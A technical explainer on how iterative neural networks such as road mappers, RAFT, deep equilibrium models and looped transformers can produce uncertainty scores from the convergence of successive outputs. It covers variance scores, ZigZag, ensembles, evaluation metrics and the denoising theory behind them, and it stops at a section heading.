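# Uncertainty estimation in iterative neural networks and its use for flagging unreliable outputs

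## Iterative networks and the job of an uncertainty score

An iterative neural network applies the same computation several times to one input, and each pass uses the output or internal state of the previous one. An ordinary feed-forward network computes its answer in a single pass. Uncertainty estimation assigns each output a number for how far to trust it, so that a person or another program can set doubtful outputs aside. An iterative network produces a sequence of answers for each input, which may settle at once, settle slowly or keep changing, and engineers can use that behaviour as a sign of how reliable the last answer is.

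In the simplest arrangement the network receives its own previous answer as an extra input. Durasov, Oner and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Uncertainty Estimation in Iterative Neural Networks*, write the update as

$$y_i = f(x, y_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the input, $f$ is the trained network and $y_0$ is blank, for instance all zeros. After $N$ passes, $y_N$ is the answer. One of their applications is road mapping: $x$ is an aerial photograph and each output is a map of the distance from every pixel to the nearest road. On the first pass the network has only the photograph and a blank sheet, and its map may show a road that breaks off under some trees and starts again beyond them. On the second pass that map comes in along with the photograph, and two stubs of road pointing at each other are good evidence that a segment joins them. The third pass redraws the map once more. Where the roads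 lie in plain view the three maps hardly differ. Where trees cover a road they differ a good deal, even in a case where the final map is right.

### Kinds of iterative network

The road mapper is a network that takes its own output as input. Networks for optical flow, the task of estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames, are closely related. *RAFT* (Teed and Deng, 2020) starts from a flow field of zeros and adds a correction at every step. The same small recurrent unit computes every correction, and it can run more than 100 times without diverging.

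A deep equilibrium model has no set number of passes. Its output is by definition a fixed point, a state $z^*$ that one more pass leaves unchanged, so $z^* = f(z^*, x)$. The simplest way to find it is to start from zero and apply $f$ until two successive states differ by less than a chosen tolerance (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025, *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*). Stronger numerical solvers reach it in fewer steps.

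Small recursive networks that solve puzzles such as Sudokus and mazes keep a draft solution in an internal state and revise it over many passes. Some have a halting head, a small extra output trained to predict whether the current answer is correct, so that the network can stop when the prediction is positive.

Looped language models run the same block of layers several times for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models, including Huginn, which repeats a core of four layers, and Ouro, which learns a probability of leaving the loop at each step. The survey also covers hierarchical designs, in which one core makes several quick updates within each slow update of another.

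Iterative networks differ in what an observer can read between passes. Teed and Deng compare every intermediate flow field with the true one during training, so each is a usable answer. Huginn's training corrects only the final prediction, so its intermediate states need not resemble answers. A convergence score, meaning any number computed from how much or for how long the successive outputs change, is therefore easier to interpret for a road map than for the hidden state of a language model.

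### Likely errors and unfamiliar inputs

People want two things from an uncertainty score. It should rank outputs by likely error, so that discarding the most uncertain tenth of outputs removes much more than a tenth of the mistakes. It should also separate familiar inputs from those too unfamiliar for the network to answer reliably.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, which changes the appearance but not the correct label (a cartoon of a cat in place of a photograph), from semantic shift, which introduces a class the network has no label for. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the network err, often in ways people can't see.

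Ranking errors and detecting out-of-distribution inputs have different best possible scores, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) sets out. For ranking errors, the best score is the expected loss of the network's prediction at that input. For out-of-distribution detection, it is the density ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which is how often the input turns up among unfamiliar data divided by how often it turns up among familiar data. This ratio does not depend on the correct label or the network. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms.

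A score can do well on the first test but fail the second, either because familiar inputs are ambiguous or because unfamiliar inputs get confident answers. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several objects and have several defensible labels, and Li and colleagues found that classifiers were markedly less certain about them. When they used uncertainty to tell these images from unfamiliar ones, the result was about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier of cats and dogs, meanwhile, may confidently label an aeroplane that happens to have features that separate cats from dogs. In Li and colleagues' tests on striped textures, the usual uncertainty scores did no better than chance.

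In their language experiment, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. An uncertainty threshold set to accept 95% of those pairs also accepted over 95% of the pairs from a second collection, SNLI, which poses the same task with the same three labels. If the model answers the SNLI pairs correctly, its low uncertainty is appropriate for ranking outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, even though it fails to identify the pairs as unfamiliar.

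The two tests agree more on some datasets than on others. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen uncertainty methods on small photographs, each labelled by about fifty people. They ranked the methods by how well each located the part of the error due to the model, and again by how well each detected unfamiliar images. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.18 for unfamiliar images resembling the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. For estimating age from faces, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also reports that methods with better out-of-distribution detection did not necessarily find more of the errors on familiar scans.

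### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) makes the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. More data of the same kind would reduce only the epistemic part.

Paplhám and colleagues compare two photographs. The first is so unclear that the true probabilities of cat and dog are equal, and the classifier predicts them correctly. The expected loss is 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms), all of it aleatoric, so further training would not reduce it. The second is clearly a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55. The loss here is 0.60 nats, all of it epistemic. Someone who wants to avoid mistakes should set aside the unclear photograph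 first, while the clear one is the better choice for finding what the network has yet to learn.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed. A coin toss is the textbook case of aleatoric uncertainty, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that full knowledge of the coin's physical state would make the toss more predictable, and the same uncertainty would then count as epistemic. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers need more concepts than these two terms can cover. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can also contradict each other, as *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) shows. Suppose only two candidate models remain, each certain of a different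 answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero if it is defined as the number of models remaining.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that noise and reducible ignorance are not the only kinds of uncertainty. It constructs an uncertainty that is not noise and that no amount of ordinary data would reduce, though a single observation of a different kind removes it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes a modest fix, which is to keep both words but name the resource, such as more data, that would reduce the uncertainty. The dispute matters less for convergence scores because Durasov and colleagues expect both kinds of uncertainty to slow the network's convergence, so a high score would not show which kind is present.

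### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Any new uncertainty score has to be compared with two established methods. One is the deep ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed training several networks with a proper scoring rule (a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones), smoothing their predictions by training on adversarial examples, and combining the networks. Some users simplify this method. For example, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which sorts real astronomical detections from artefacts, trains copies of one architecture from different random starting weights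 and uses the standard deviation of their predicted probabilities as the uncertainty estimate.

A classifier's uncertainty can also be split into two parts. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part. The difference between them, called mutual information, is the epistemic part. If two members both give cat and dog 0.5 each, the total is 0.693 nats and the epistemic part is zero. If one member gives cat 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the averaged prediction is still even, so the total is still 0.693 nats. But each member's own entropy is only 0.325 nats, so the epistemic part, which comes from their disagreement, is 0.368 nats.

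This disagreement may not reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. According to the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), epistemic uncertainty should be near zero inside the training data and high outside it. Li and colleagues counter that unlimited familiar data would reduce epistemic uncertainty to zero, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

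Experimental results also conflict. Hofman and colleagues found mutual information the best measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, found the epistemic part the weakest of the scores they tried on a mixture of 80% familiar and 20% unfamiliar images. They measured accuracy on the images left after removing the most uncertain, so their test also rewarded catching mistakes on familiar images, which may account for some of the difference. They also show that an ensemble of $M$ members can add at most $\log M$ to the entropy, about 1.6 nats for five members, so slight and extreme unfamiliarity may get similar values.

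Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen parts of a network to zero at each step. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed keeping it on at prediction time, running the network several times on the same input and treating the spread of the answers as uncertainty. Durasov and colleagues regard these estimates as less reliable than those of ensembles. On one set of road maps, dropout also reduced accuracy, lowering a measure of how well the map preserves path lengths from 65.0 to 58.8.

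They give these costs relative to a single ordinary network:

| Method | Training time | Prediction time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 5× | 5× | 5× |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1× | 5× | 1× |
| Iterative network, car and wing shapes | 2× | 3× | 1× |
| Iterative network, road maps | 2.8× | 2.7× | not given |
| Ensemble of iterative networks, road maps | 14× | 13.5× | not given |

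A team that already runs an iterative network for its accuracy gets the uncertainty score with almost no extra computation, because the network already makes the necessary passes. A team with an ordinary network would have to train an iterative one and accept predictions that take about three times as long. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that deep ensembles are still widely regarded as the empirical state of the art, so they remain the benchmark.

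### Measures of a good score

The commonest measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. It has a simpler meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting one half. Six invented map tiles are enough to compute it by hand:

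| Tile | Uncertainty score | Map wrong? | Input unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.6 | yes | no |
| C | 0.5 | no | no |
| D | 0.3 | yes | no |
| E | 0.3 | no | yes |
| F | 0.2 | no | yes |

For error detection, the bad cases are tiles A, B and D and the good ones are C, E and F, which makes nine pairs of one bad and one good tile. A and B each score higher than all three good tiles, which gives 6 points. D scores lower than C, the same as E and higher than F, which gives 1.5 points because a tie counts as half. The AUROC is 7.5/9, or 0.83.

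If the unfamiliar tiles A, E and F are the bad cases instead, A again wins three pairs, E gets half a point for its tie with D, and F wins none. The same six scores now give 3.5/9, or 0.39, which is worse than guessing. The network mapped two of the unfamiliar places correctly, so its low uncertainty scores there were appropriate for the maps but did not help identify the places as unfamiliar.

PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, and recall is the share of bad cases that are flagged. When the bad cases are wrong maps, a threshold of 0.6 flags tiles A and B, with perfect precision and a recall of two thirds. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 also catches D, but it flags five tiles, only three of which are wrong.

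*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends this measure when unfamiliar inputs are rare. To see why, suppose an alarm catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. If there are 500 of each, nine alarms in ten are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the alarm catches 9 and raises 99 false alarms, so one alarm in twelve is correct. AUROC would be the same in both cases.

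Error–uncertainty correlation is the Pearson coefficient between the score and the size of the error. Durasov and colleagues average both over square crops of 512 by 512 pixels before computing it. The coefficient measures how close their relationship is to a straight line, so it can be below 1 even when the score ranks errors perfectly.

The relative area under the lift curve, or rAULC, depends only on how outputs are ordered by certainty. It sorts outputs from most to least certain, measures how much better the most certain portion is than a random portion of the same size, and divides the resulting area by the area a perfect ordering would give. Durasov and colleagues describe it as a measure of calibration, though it does not check whether outputs with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time.

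Expected calibration error does check that. The version in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) sorts predictions into 15 equal bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. A score with a low calibration error can still be useless for flagging errors. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time and attaches 0.8 to every answer has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Published values can also differ in scale. Under this definition the error cannot exceed 1, yet Durasov and colleagues report values as high as 1.758 for wing shapes, so their figures must use another formula or scale and can be compared only with one another.

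## Computing a score from successive outputs

The most direct convergence score is the variance of the successive outputs. Durasov and colleagues compute it in five steps:

1. Give the network an extra input that can hold an answer. Their road mapper is a U-Net, a standard convolutional network that turns one image into another, and the previous distance map goes in as one more channel beside the photograph.
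2. Train the network with a loss that compares every output, from the first pass to the last, with the correct answer.
3. To make a prediction, start from a blank answer, run $N$ passes and keep all $N$ outputs. For roads $N$ was 3.
4. At each pixel, take the variance of the $N$ values. For a car or a wing, whose surface is a mesh of nodes with a predicted air pressure at each, take it at each node.
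5. Average the variances over all pixels or nodes to get one number for the whole output.

The training loss is a plain sum, in which $\mathcal{D}$ is any measure of distance and $y^{\text{gt}}$ is the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{D}(y_i, y^{\text{gt}})$$

The score at pixel or node $j$, with $\bar{y}^{\,j}$ for the mean of its $N$ values, is

$$U^{j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i^{\,j} - \bar{y}^{\,j}\right)^2$$

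Suppose three passes give one pixel the values 10.0, 10.4 and 10.5. Their mean is 10.3, and they differ from it by −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The squares of these differences add up to 0.14, and dividing by three gives a variance of about 0.047. If another pixel gets 10, 14 and 9, the mean is 11, the differences are −1, 3 and −2, the squares add up to 14, and the variance is about 4.67, a hundred times as large. Some software divides by $N-1$ instead of the number of passes $N$, which gives 0.07 and 7. Both versions rank the inputs the same way as long as every input gets the same number of passes.

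The variances in step 4 form a map of where the answer is uncertain, but averaging them in step 5 can hide a small region that matters. Durasov and colleagues evaluate the score on crops of 262,144 pixels. If 2,000 pixels in a crop cover a road under trees and have a variance of 10, and the rest have zero variance, the average is 0.08. A crop with a harmless variance of 0.1 everywhere would score higher. Someone checking road maps by hand would do better to look at the variance map or rank crops by a high percentile of their pixel variances.

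Durasov and colleagues treat the variance as a measure of how fast the outputs converge, which is only roughly right. For example, the first outputs for two inputs might be 1 and 10 units from their final answers, with each later pass halving the distance. Both sets of outputs converge at the same rate, but the second has a hundred times the variance. The score therefore depends on both how far off the early answers were and how quickly later passes corrected them. This may not matter in practice, because a poor first answer is itself a sign of a difficult input.

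### Why every output enters the loss

If the loss covers only $y_N$, training does not require $y_1$ and $y_2$ to resemble answers. The network can then use the extra channel to store intermediate results and still produce a good final answer. Its outputs might therefore change a great deal even on an easy photograph, so the variance would be high for all inputs and a poor measure of difficulty.

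Summing the loss over all outputs removes that freedom. It trains the network to make its first output as accurate as possible and to keep correct outputs unchanged on later passes. The outputs agree on inputs like those in the training data because training pushed each of them towards the same target, but no training example forces them to agree on unfamiliar inputs. Durasov and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. They interpret each pass as a step towards more probable answers, and this argument requires the current answer to be near the right peak already.

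They test a cheaper form of supervision on a toy problem in their appendix. A small network with two inputs, $x$ and the previous answer, learns curves of the form $\sin(ax)\cos(bx)$ from points between 0 and 1. For each training point they draw a random whole number $t$ from 1 to 5, run $t$ passes, and penalise only the error of the last one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k}\left(r_k - y_k^{(t_k)}\right)^2$$

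Here $r_k$ is the correct value for point $k$. If a new $t$ is drawn each time a point comes up, the expected loss is one fifth of the sum over all five outputs, so the gradient has the same direction on average as the gradient of that sum. Drawing $t$ this way reduces the average number of passes per point from five to three but makes training noisier.

After training, the five outputs almost coincide for $x$ between 0 and 1 but oscillate strongly outside that range. How they oscillate depends on details that should be irrelevant to the task, such as the activation function and the random starting weights. Two networks with different starting weights gave similar curves inside the range and very different ones outside it. Durasov and colleagues conclude that large variation is always a warning sign. The toy problem does not establish the converse, that small variation means a correct answer.

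The looped language model Huginn uses a related scheme. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained it on the final prediction only, but drew the number of passes at random, with a mean of about 32. Many different depths therefore serve as the last one during training, but training almost never stops after only a few passes. This shows in Huginn's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation from four options, where it scores 65.2% after 32 passes but only 29.3% after one, barely above chance. A variance over all 32 outputs would include several early outputs that are barely usable as answers, so an uncertainty score for such a network should leave out the first few passes or use only the last ones.

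Supervising early outputs can cost some final accuracy, though the cost seems small. Le and colleagues report an experiment with a model from the Gemma family that runs a block of nine layers twice. The weight on the final loss stayed at 1 while the weight on the first output's loss varied:

| Weight on the first output | Accuracy of the first output | Accuracy of the final output |
|---|---|---|
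| 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 46.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 47.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.30 | 48.5% | 52.2% |

Durasov and colleagues go further than this experiment by weighting all outputs equally. Their road-mapping network still made better maps than a single-pass U-Net, so equal weights did not remove the benefit of iterating.

### Other ways to measure convergence

Variance ignores the order of the outputs. The values 10, 14, 9 have the same variance as 9, 10, 14, although only the first sequence changes direction. Other scores use the order, and they can rank the same inputs differently. Four invented sequences show how:

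| Successive outputs | Variance | Size of last change | Passes until a change below 0.5 | Change between the last two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 10.4, 10.5 | 0.047 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 10, 14, 9 | 4.67 | 5 | not within 3 | 9 |
| 6, 10, 10 | 3.56 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 9, 10, 11 | 0.67 | 1 | not within 3 | 0 |

The **size of the last change** is the distance between the last two outputs, $\|y_N - y_{N-1}\|$. It suits networks that run many passes or whose early outputs mean little, because it ignores all earlier outputs. In the sequence 6, 10, 10, the poor first output makes the variance high, but the network has settled and the last change is zero. With only three passes, the variance is probably the safer choice, since it uses all the outputs and a single small change can occur by chance.

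The last change can also be measured on hidden states, where there may be no readable answer to compare. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, studied it as a rule for stopping the loop in a small language model. Steps inside a loop shrank quickly, typically within 5 to 10 passes, but the state followed a spiral, with successive steps at angles of roughly 50 to 60 degrees in later stages of training. A threshold on step size can stop such a loop too early, while the state is still turning.

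Their alternative compares each step with the one before:

$$a^{(k)} = \left\|\Delta^{(k)} - \Delta^{(k-1)}\right\|, \qquad \Delta^{(k)} = x^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the hidden state after $k$ passes. The loop stops when this "acceleration" stays below a threshold twice in a row. As they loosened the threshold from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$, the time per token fell from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss of quality, while the rule based on step size lost quality beyond $10^{-3}$.

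That result concerns when to stop, not whether the answer is wrong. As an uncertainty score, acceleration can miss outputs that are still changing. In the table, the sequence 9, 10, 11 moves by a full unit per pass, but its acceleration is zero because the rate is constant. Geiping and colleagues saw hidden states in Huginn that drift steadily in one direction, so the case isn't purely hypothetical.

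**Number of passes until the change is small.** The network runs until two successive outputs differ by less than a tolerance, and the number of passes is the score. This needs no extra computation if the network already stops this way, as a deep equilibrium model does. Durasov and colleagues used the score to compare shapes, and familiar shapes generally needed fewer passes. Many inputs tie because the score is a whole number, and all inputs that fail to settle before the pass limit get the same score. Nearly every input scores 2 if the tolerance is too loose, or reaches the limit if it is too strict.

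The count also depends on where the loop starts. Huginn normally starts each token from random noise. When Geiping and colleagues started each token from the previous token's final state instead, the model needed one or two fewer passes on average. Counts are therefore comparable only between inputs with the same starting rule. They may also reflect the subject matter. Huginn took about 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, but this does not necessarily mean its answers on morals were correspondingly worse.

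**Divergence between successive distributions.** A classifier or language model gives a probability to each class or token, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{c} p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new output distribution from the previous one is zero when the two are identical. If a classifier moves from 60% cat and 40% dog to 90% cat and 10% dog, the divergence is 0.23 nats, whereas a score based on labels would be zero because the predicted label has not changed. The divergence also gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. With two classes, a rise from 0.1% to 1% gives a divergence nearly 90 times as large as a rise from 50% to 50.9%, although both are changes of 0.9 percentage points.

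KL divergence is not symmetric. In the cat and dog example, the divergence of the old distribution from the new one is 0.31 nats. Someone copying a threshold can therefore apply it in the wrong direction. Geiping and colleagues stop Huginn when the divergence falls below $5 \times 10^{-4}$, but Le and colleagues later describe that rule with the older distribution first, while Pappone and colleagues put the newer one first.

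The divergence is the natural choice when the outputs are probabilities, because it leaves out changes in the hidden state that don't affect the answer. Some of Huginn's hidden states orbit instead of settling, so the last change in the state can stay large while the predicted token remains the same. However, the divergence takes more computation, because the hidden state has to be turned into probabilities after every pass being compared. In Huginn, this means running the network's final layers on a state of 5,280 numbers per token and scoring all 65,536 entries in the vocabulary. Pappone and colleagues found that a KL rule kept text quality steady but was slower than their own rule for this reason.

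### ZigZag, a method with two passes

*ZigZag* (2022), an earlier method by Durasov and three co-authors, computes a score from only two passes and applies to ordinary networks not designed to iterate. It changes only the first layer. A network that took $p$ numbers as input and returned $k$ numbers now takes $p + k$, with the extra $k$ inputs reserved for an answer. If the first layer has 8 units, this adds $8k$ weights.

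In training the network sees each example in two versions. In one, the places for the answer are blank. In the other they hold the correct answer. The target is the same both times:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{D}\big(f(x, 0),\, y\big) + \mathcal{D}\big(f(x, y),\, y\big)$$

At prediction time no correct answer is available, so the network's own first answer takes its place:

$$y_0 = f(x, 0), \qquad y_1 = f(x, y_0), \qquad \text{score} = \|y_0 - y_1\|$$

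(Here $y_0$ is the first real answer, whereas for the iterative networks above it is the blank start.) With two outputs, the distance and the variance score rank inputs in the same order, because the variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference.

The second pass works as a check on the first because every label supplied with an image during training was correct. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits is given an image of a 9. If the first pass answers "9", the second pass receives the image with the label 9, a combination like those in training, and the network has learned to respond with "9". If the first pass answers "4", the second receives the image with the label 4. The training loss didn't constrain the output for such a mismatched pair, so the network may repeat "4", switch to "9" or spread its probability over several digits. Any response other than a confident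 "4" creates a distance between the two answers.

The same thing can happen when the image is unfamiliar, such as a photograph of a shoe, because the pair is then outside the training data whatever its label. *ZigZag*, a page in the documentation of the software library lightning-uq-box, quotes the method's developers, who attribute epistemic uncertainty to an unfamiliar $x$ and aleatoric uncertainty to an erroneous $y$. The second attribution is imprecise, because a classifier can mislabel a clear image when it has had too little training, and that error is epistemic by the usual definition.

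An unpredictable second output may also be the same as the first. A network can satisfy the second term of the loss perfectly by copying the answer from input to output. It would then copy its own wrong answers too, so $y_1$ would equal $y_0$ for every input and the score would always be zero. The loss does not exclude this solution, so ZigZag depends on the trained network continuing to use $x$ even when it is given an answer. Anyone who trains one should check for copying. A simple test is to pair familiar inputs with deliberately wrong answers and see whether the output moves away from those answers.

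The iterative networks of the 2024 paper are somewhat protected against copying. In training, their second pass receives the output of the first, mistakes included, and the loss penalizes a copied mistake as much as a new one. Disagreement between the two passes therefore often reflects a correction that the network learned to make, whereas in ZigZag it reflects a reaction to an input-output pair that training never covered.

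The blank also needs to be chosen carefully, because zero is a legitimate answer in many tasks. For example, a pixel on a road has distance zero to the nearest road, and programmers usually number classes from zero. If the blank is also zero, the network receives the same input for "no answer yet" and "the answer is zero". lightning-uq-box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.zigzag*, which adapts the original authors' code, sets the blank to −100 by default, and a comment recommends a value far from the training targets.

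### Choices for an implementer

**Number of passes.** A convergence score needs at least two outputs. Three outputs give two changes to compare, which is enough to see whether the changes are shrinking. Durasov and colleagues ran three passes for roads and found that their networks for shapes often needed only three to converge. Running more passes at prediction time than in training may make the network unstable, so the simplest policy is to use the same number for both.

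The number of passes should stay fixed once someone has chosen an alarm threshold, because the variance depends on it. If two more passes extend the sequence 10.0, 10.4, 10.5 with 10.5 and 10.5, the variance drops from 0.047 to 0.038 even though the final output is the same. For the same reason, if a network stops early on some inputs, its variances are not comparable across inputs unless the missing outputs are filled in with the last output computed.

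An iterative network returns its last output, which every pass has helped refine. The library's version of ZigZag instead uses the first output as its prediction and the second pass only to compute the score. With ZigZag, a program can therefore act on the prediction immediately and compute the score afterwards, or compute it only for inputs that matter.

**Scale of the outputs.** Variance has squared units, so switching a distance map from metres to centimetres multiplies the score by 10,000. The standard deviation, its square root, is easier to read because it has the same units as the answer. Neither measure is comparable across different quantities. Durasov and colleagues' networks for wings and cars predict both a pressure at each node and a single performance figure. In the training loss, the pressure term is weighted 100 times as heavily as the performance term for wings and 1/200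 as heavily for cars. If the raw variances of the two were averaged, the score would depend mostly on whichever quantity has the larger numbers. Dividing each quantity by its standard deviation in the training data avoids this.

Dividing by the size of the current value is another option, and Pappone and colleagues suggest it for hidden states:

$$\tilde{s}^{(k)} = \frac{\|\Delta^{(k)}\|}{\|x^{(k)}\| + \varepsilon}$$

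The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The ratio can exaggerate trivial changes in outputs that are often near zero, so it suits long vectors better than single numbers.

Scale can matter even within one output. The final road map comes from applying a threshold to the predicted distances. The distance predicted for a pixel far from any road may vary by several units without affecting the map, but the same variation at the edge of a road can determine whether the road appears at all, even though the variance is equal in both cases. If errors in the final map are what count, it may help to restrict the average to pixels whose values come near the threshold.

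For numerical outputs, the variance or the distance works directly. lightning-uq-box uses the Euclidean distance between the two answers. Classification requires choosing what to feed back and what to compare. The library feeds back only the most probable label but compares the full probabilities. First answers of 51% cat and 99% cat therefore become the same input to the second pass, which loses the information about the network's uncertainty. Feeding back the probabilities would keep that information, but the correct answers used in training are labels with no uncertainty, so an uncertain set of probabilities would be an unusual input for the network even when its top class is right.

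The library then averages the absolute difference in probability over the classes. Two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total, so the highest possible score is 0.2 with ten classes and 0.002 with a thousand. Anyone reusing a threshold on a task with a different number of classes would have to adjust it. Summing the differences instead of averaging them keeps the maximum at 2 for any number of classes.

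Prediction time is roughly proportional to the number of passes, so ZigZag takes about twice as long as an ordinary network. The increase in training time varies by task. Durasov and colleagues' iterative digit classifiers took three times as long to train as a single network, a larger increase than for roads or shapes. If the first layer is an ordinary linear one, the library trains ZigZag by putting every example in the batch twice, once with the blank and once with the correct answer, which doubles the computation per step. If the first layer is convolutional, each example gets one or the other at random with equal probability. This takes no more computation per step than ordinary training, but the network sees each version of an example only half as often.

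All passes share one set of weights, so extra passes noticeably increase memory use only during training. Computing how the weights affected the third output involves the intermediate results of all three passes. This is usually manageable with three passes but not with dozens, so Huginn's training traces the error back through at most the last eight. Le and colleagues instead describe discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed, which saves memory without leaving out the earlier passes but requires more computation.

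## When convergence indicates a correct answer and when it does not

A convergence score measures how much the outputs change from one iteration to the next, but its user wants to know how far the last output is from the truth. Durasov and colleagues connect the two by comparing an iterative network to a denoising autoencoder, which is trained to restore a clean signal from a noisy copy. A road map with gaps resembles a noisy copy of the correct map, and each pass through the network corrects it a little.

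### The comparison with denoising

The mathematics comes from Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*. They take data with probability density $p$, add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and train a network $g$ to recover the original under squared error. They prove that the best possible network satisfies

$$g(y) = y + \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial y} + o(\sigma^2)$$

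where the last term becomes negligible beside $\sigma^2$ as the noise shrinks. The change $g(y)-y$ therefore points towards more probable data, and its length is proportional to the steepness of $\log p$ at that point. Durasov and colleagues carry this over to answers $y$ for a given input $x$:

$$y_{i+1} - y_i = f(x, y_i) - y_i \;\propto\; \frac{\partial \log p(y_i \mid x)}{\partial y_i}$$

Each pass is then a step uphill, towards answers that are more probable given the input.

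Noisy data should slow convergence because they leave a wider range of plausible answers. If those answers follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, the best denoiser for Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ moves any answer part of the way to the mean, leaving a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ of the distance. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, that fraction is 0.2 when $s^2 = 0.25$ and 0.9 when $s^2 = 9$.

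Durasov and colleagues distinguish three cases and illustrate them with a small network trained on points from a sine curve between $x=1$ and $x=6$, with noise that grows from left to right. At $x=2$ the data are clean, the peak is sharp and the outputs settle quickly. At $x=5$ the data are noisy, the peak is broad and the outputs settle slowly. At $x=-2$ and $x=7$ the network has seen no data, $p$ need not have a clear peak, and the outputs settle slowly or move erratically. The theory supports these cases to different degrees:

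| Step in the argument | Denoising autoencoder | Iterative network |
|---|---|---|
| Changes follow the gradient of log-probability | proved for small Gaussian noise and ideal training | analogy |
| A broad peak slows convergence | follows for a normal distribution | observed on the sine curve |
| Unfamiliar inputs give erratic changes | no theorem | observed on the sine curve |

The proof assumes unlimited capacity, unlimited data and perfect training. It also assumes that the network's input is a correct answer plus a little random noise. On its second pass, however, a road-mapping network receives its own first map, which may be missing a whole street.

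A further problem with the second case is that an iterative network's previous answer was computed from $x$, so it adds no information beyond what $x$ already contains, whereas the noisy copy given to an autoencoder contains information that the network can't get elsewhere. An ideal iterative network trained with squared error would output the average of the plausible answers on the first pass and repeat it on every later pass, so its variance across passes would be zero however noisy the data were. The slow convergence at $x=5$ must therefore come from the limits of a finite, imperfectly trained network, and a different architecture may not slow down on the same inputs.

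For unfamiliar inputs, the theory may even predict the opposite of erratic outputs. Durasov and colleagues expect $p$ to be flatter for these inputs, but a flat $\log p$ has a gradient near zero, so the outputs would hardly change between iterations. Their evidence that the outputs are erratic comes from experiments.

Even in an autoencoder, a small change does not always mean a probable answer. Alain and Bengio trained one on 10,000 points along a two-dimensional spiral. The changes were close to zero on the spiral, but also halfway between its arms, where data are rare and the pulls of the two arms cancel. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, also notes that a low reconstruction error does not imply a high estimated probability. These midpoints seldom cause problems in practice, because the slightest displacement grows with each pass and carries the output away. False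 peaks in the estimated probability are more serious, because an output that reaches one will stay there. Alain and Bengio found that an autoencoder with too little capacity or poor training can have such peaks away from the data.

### From the last change to the error

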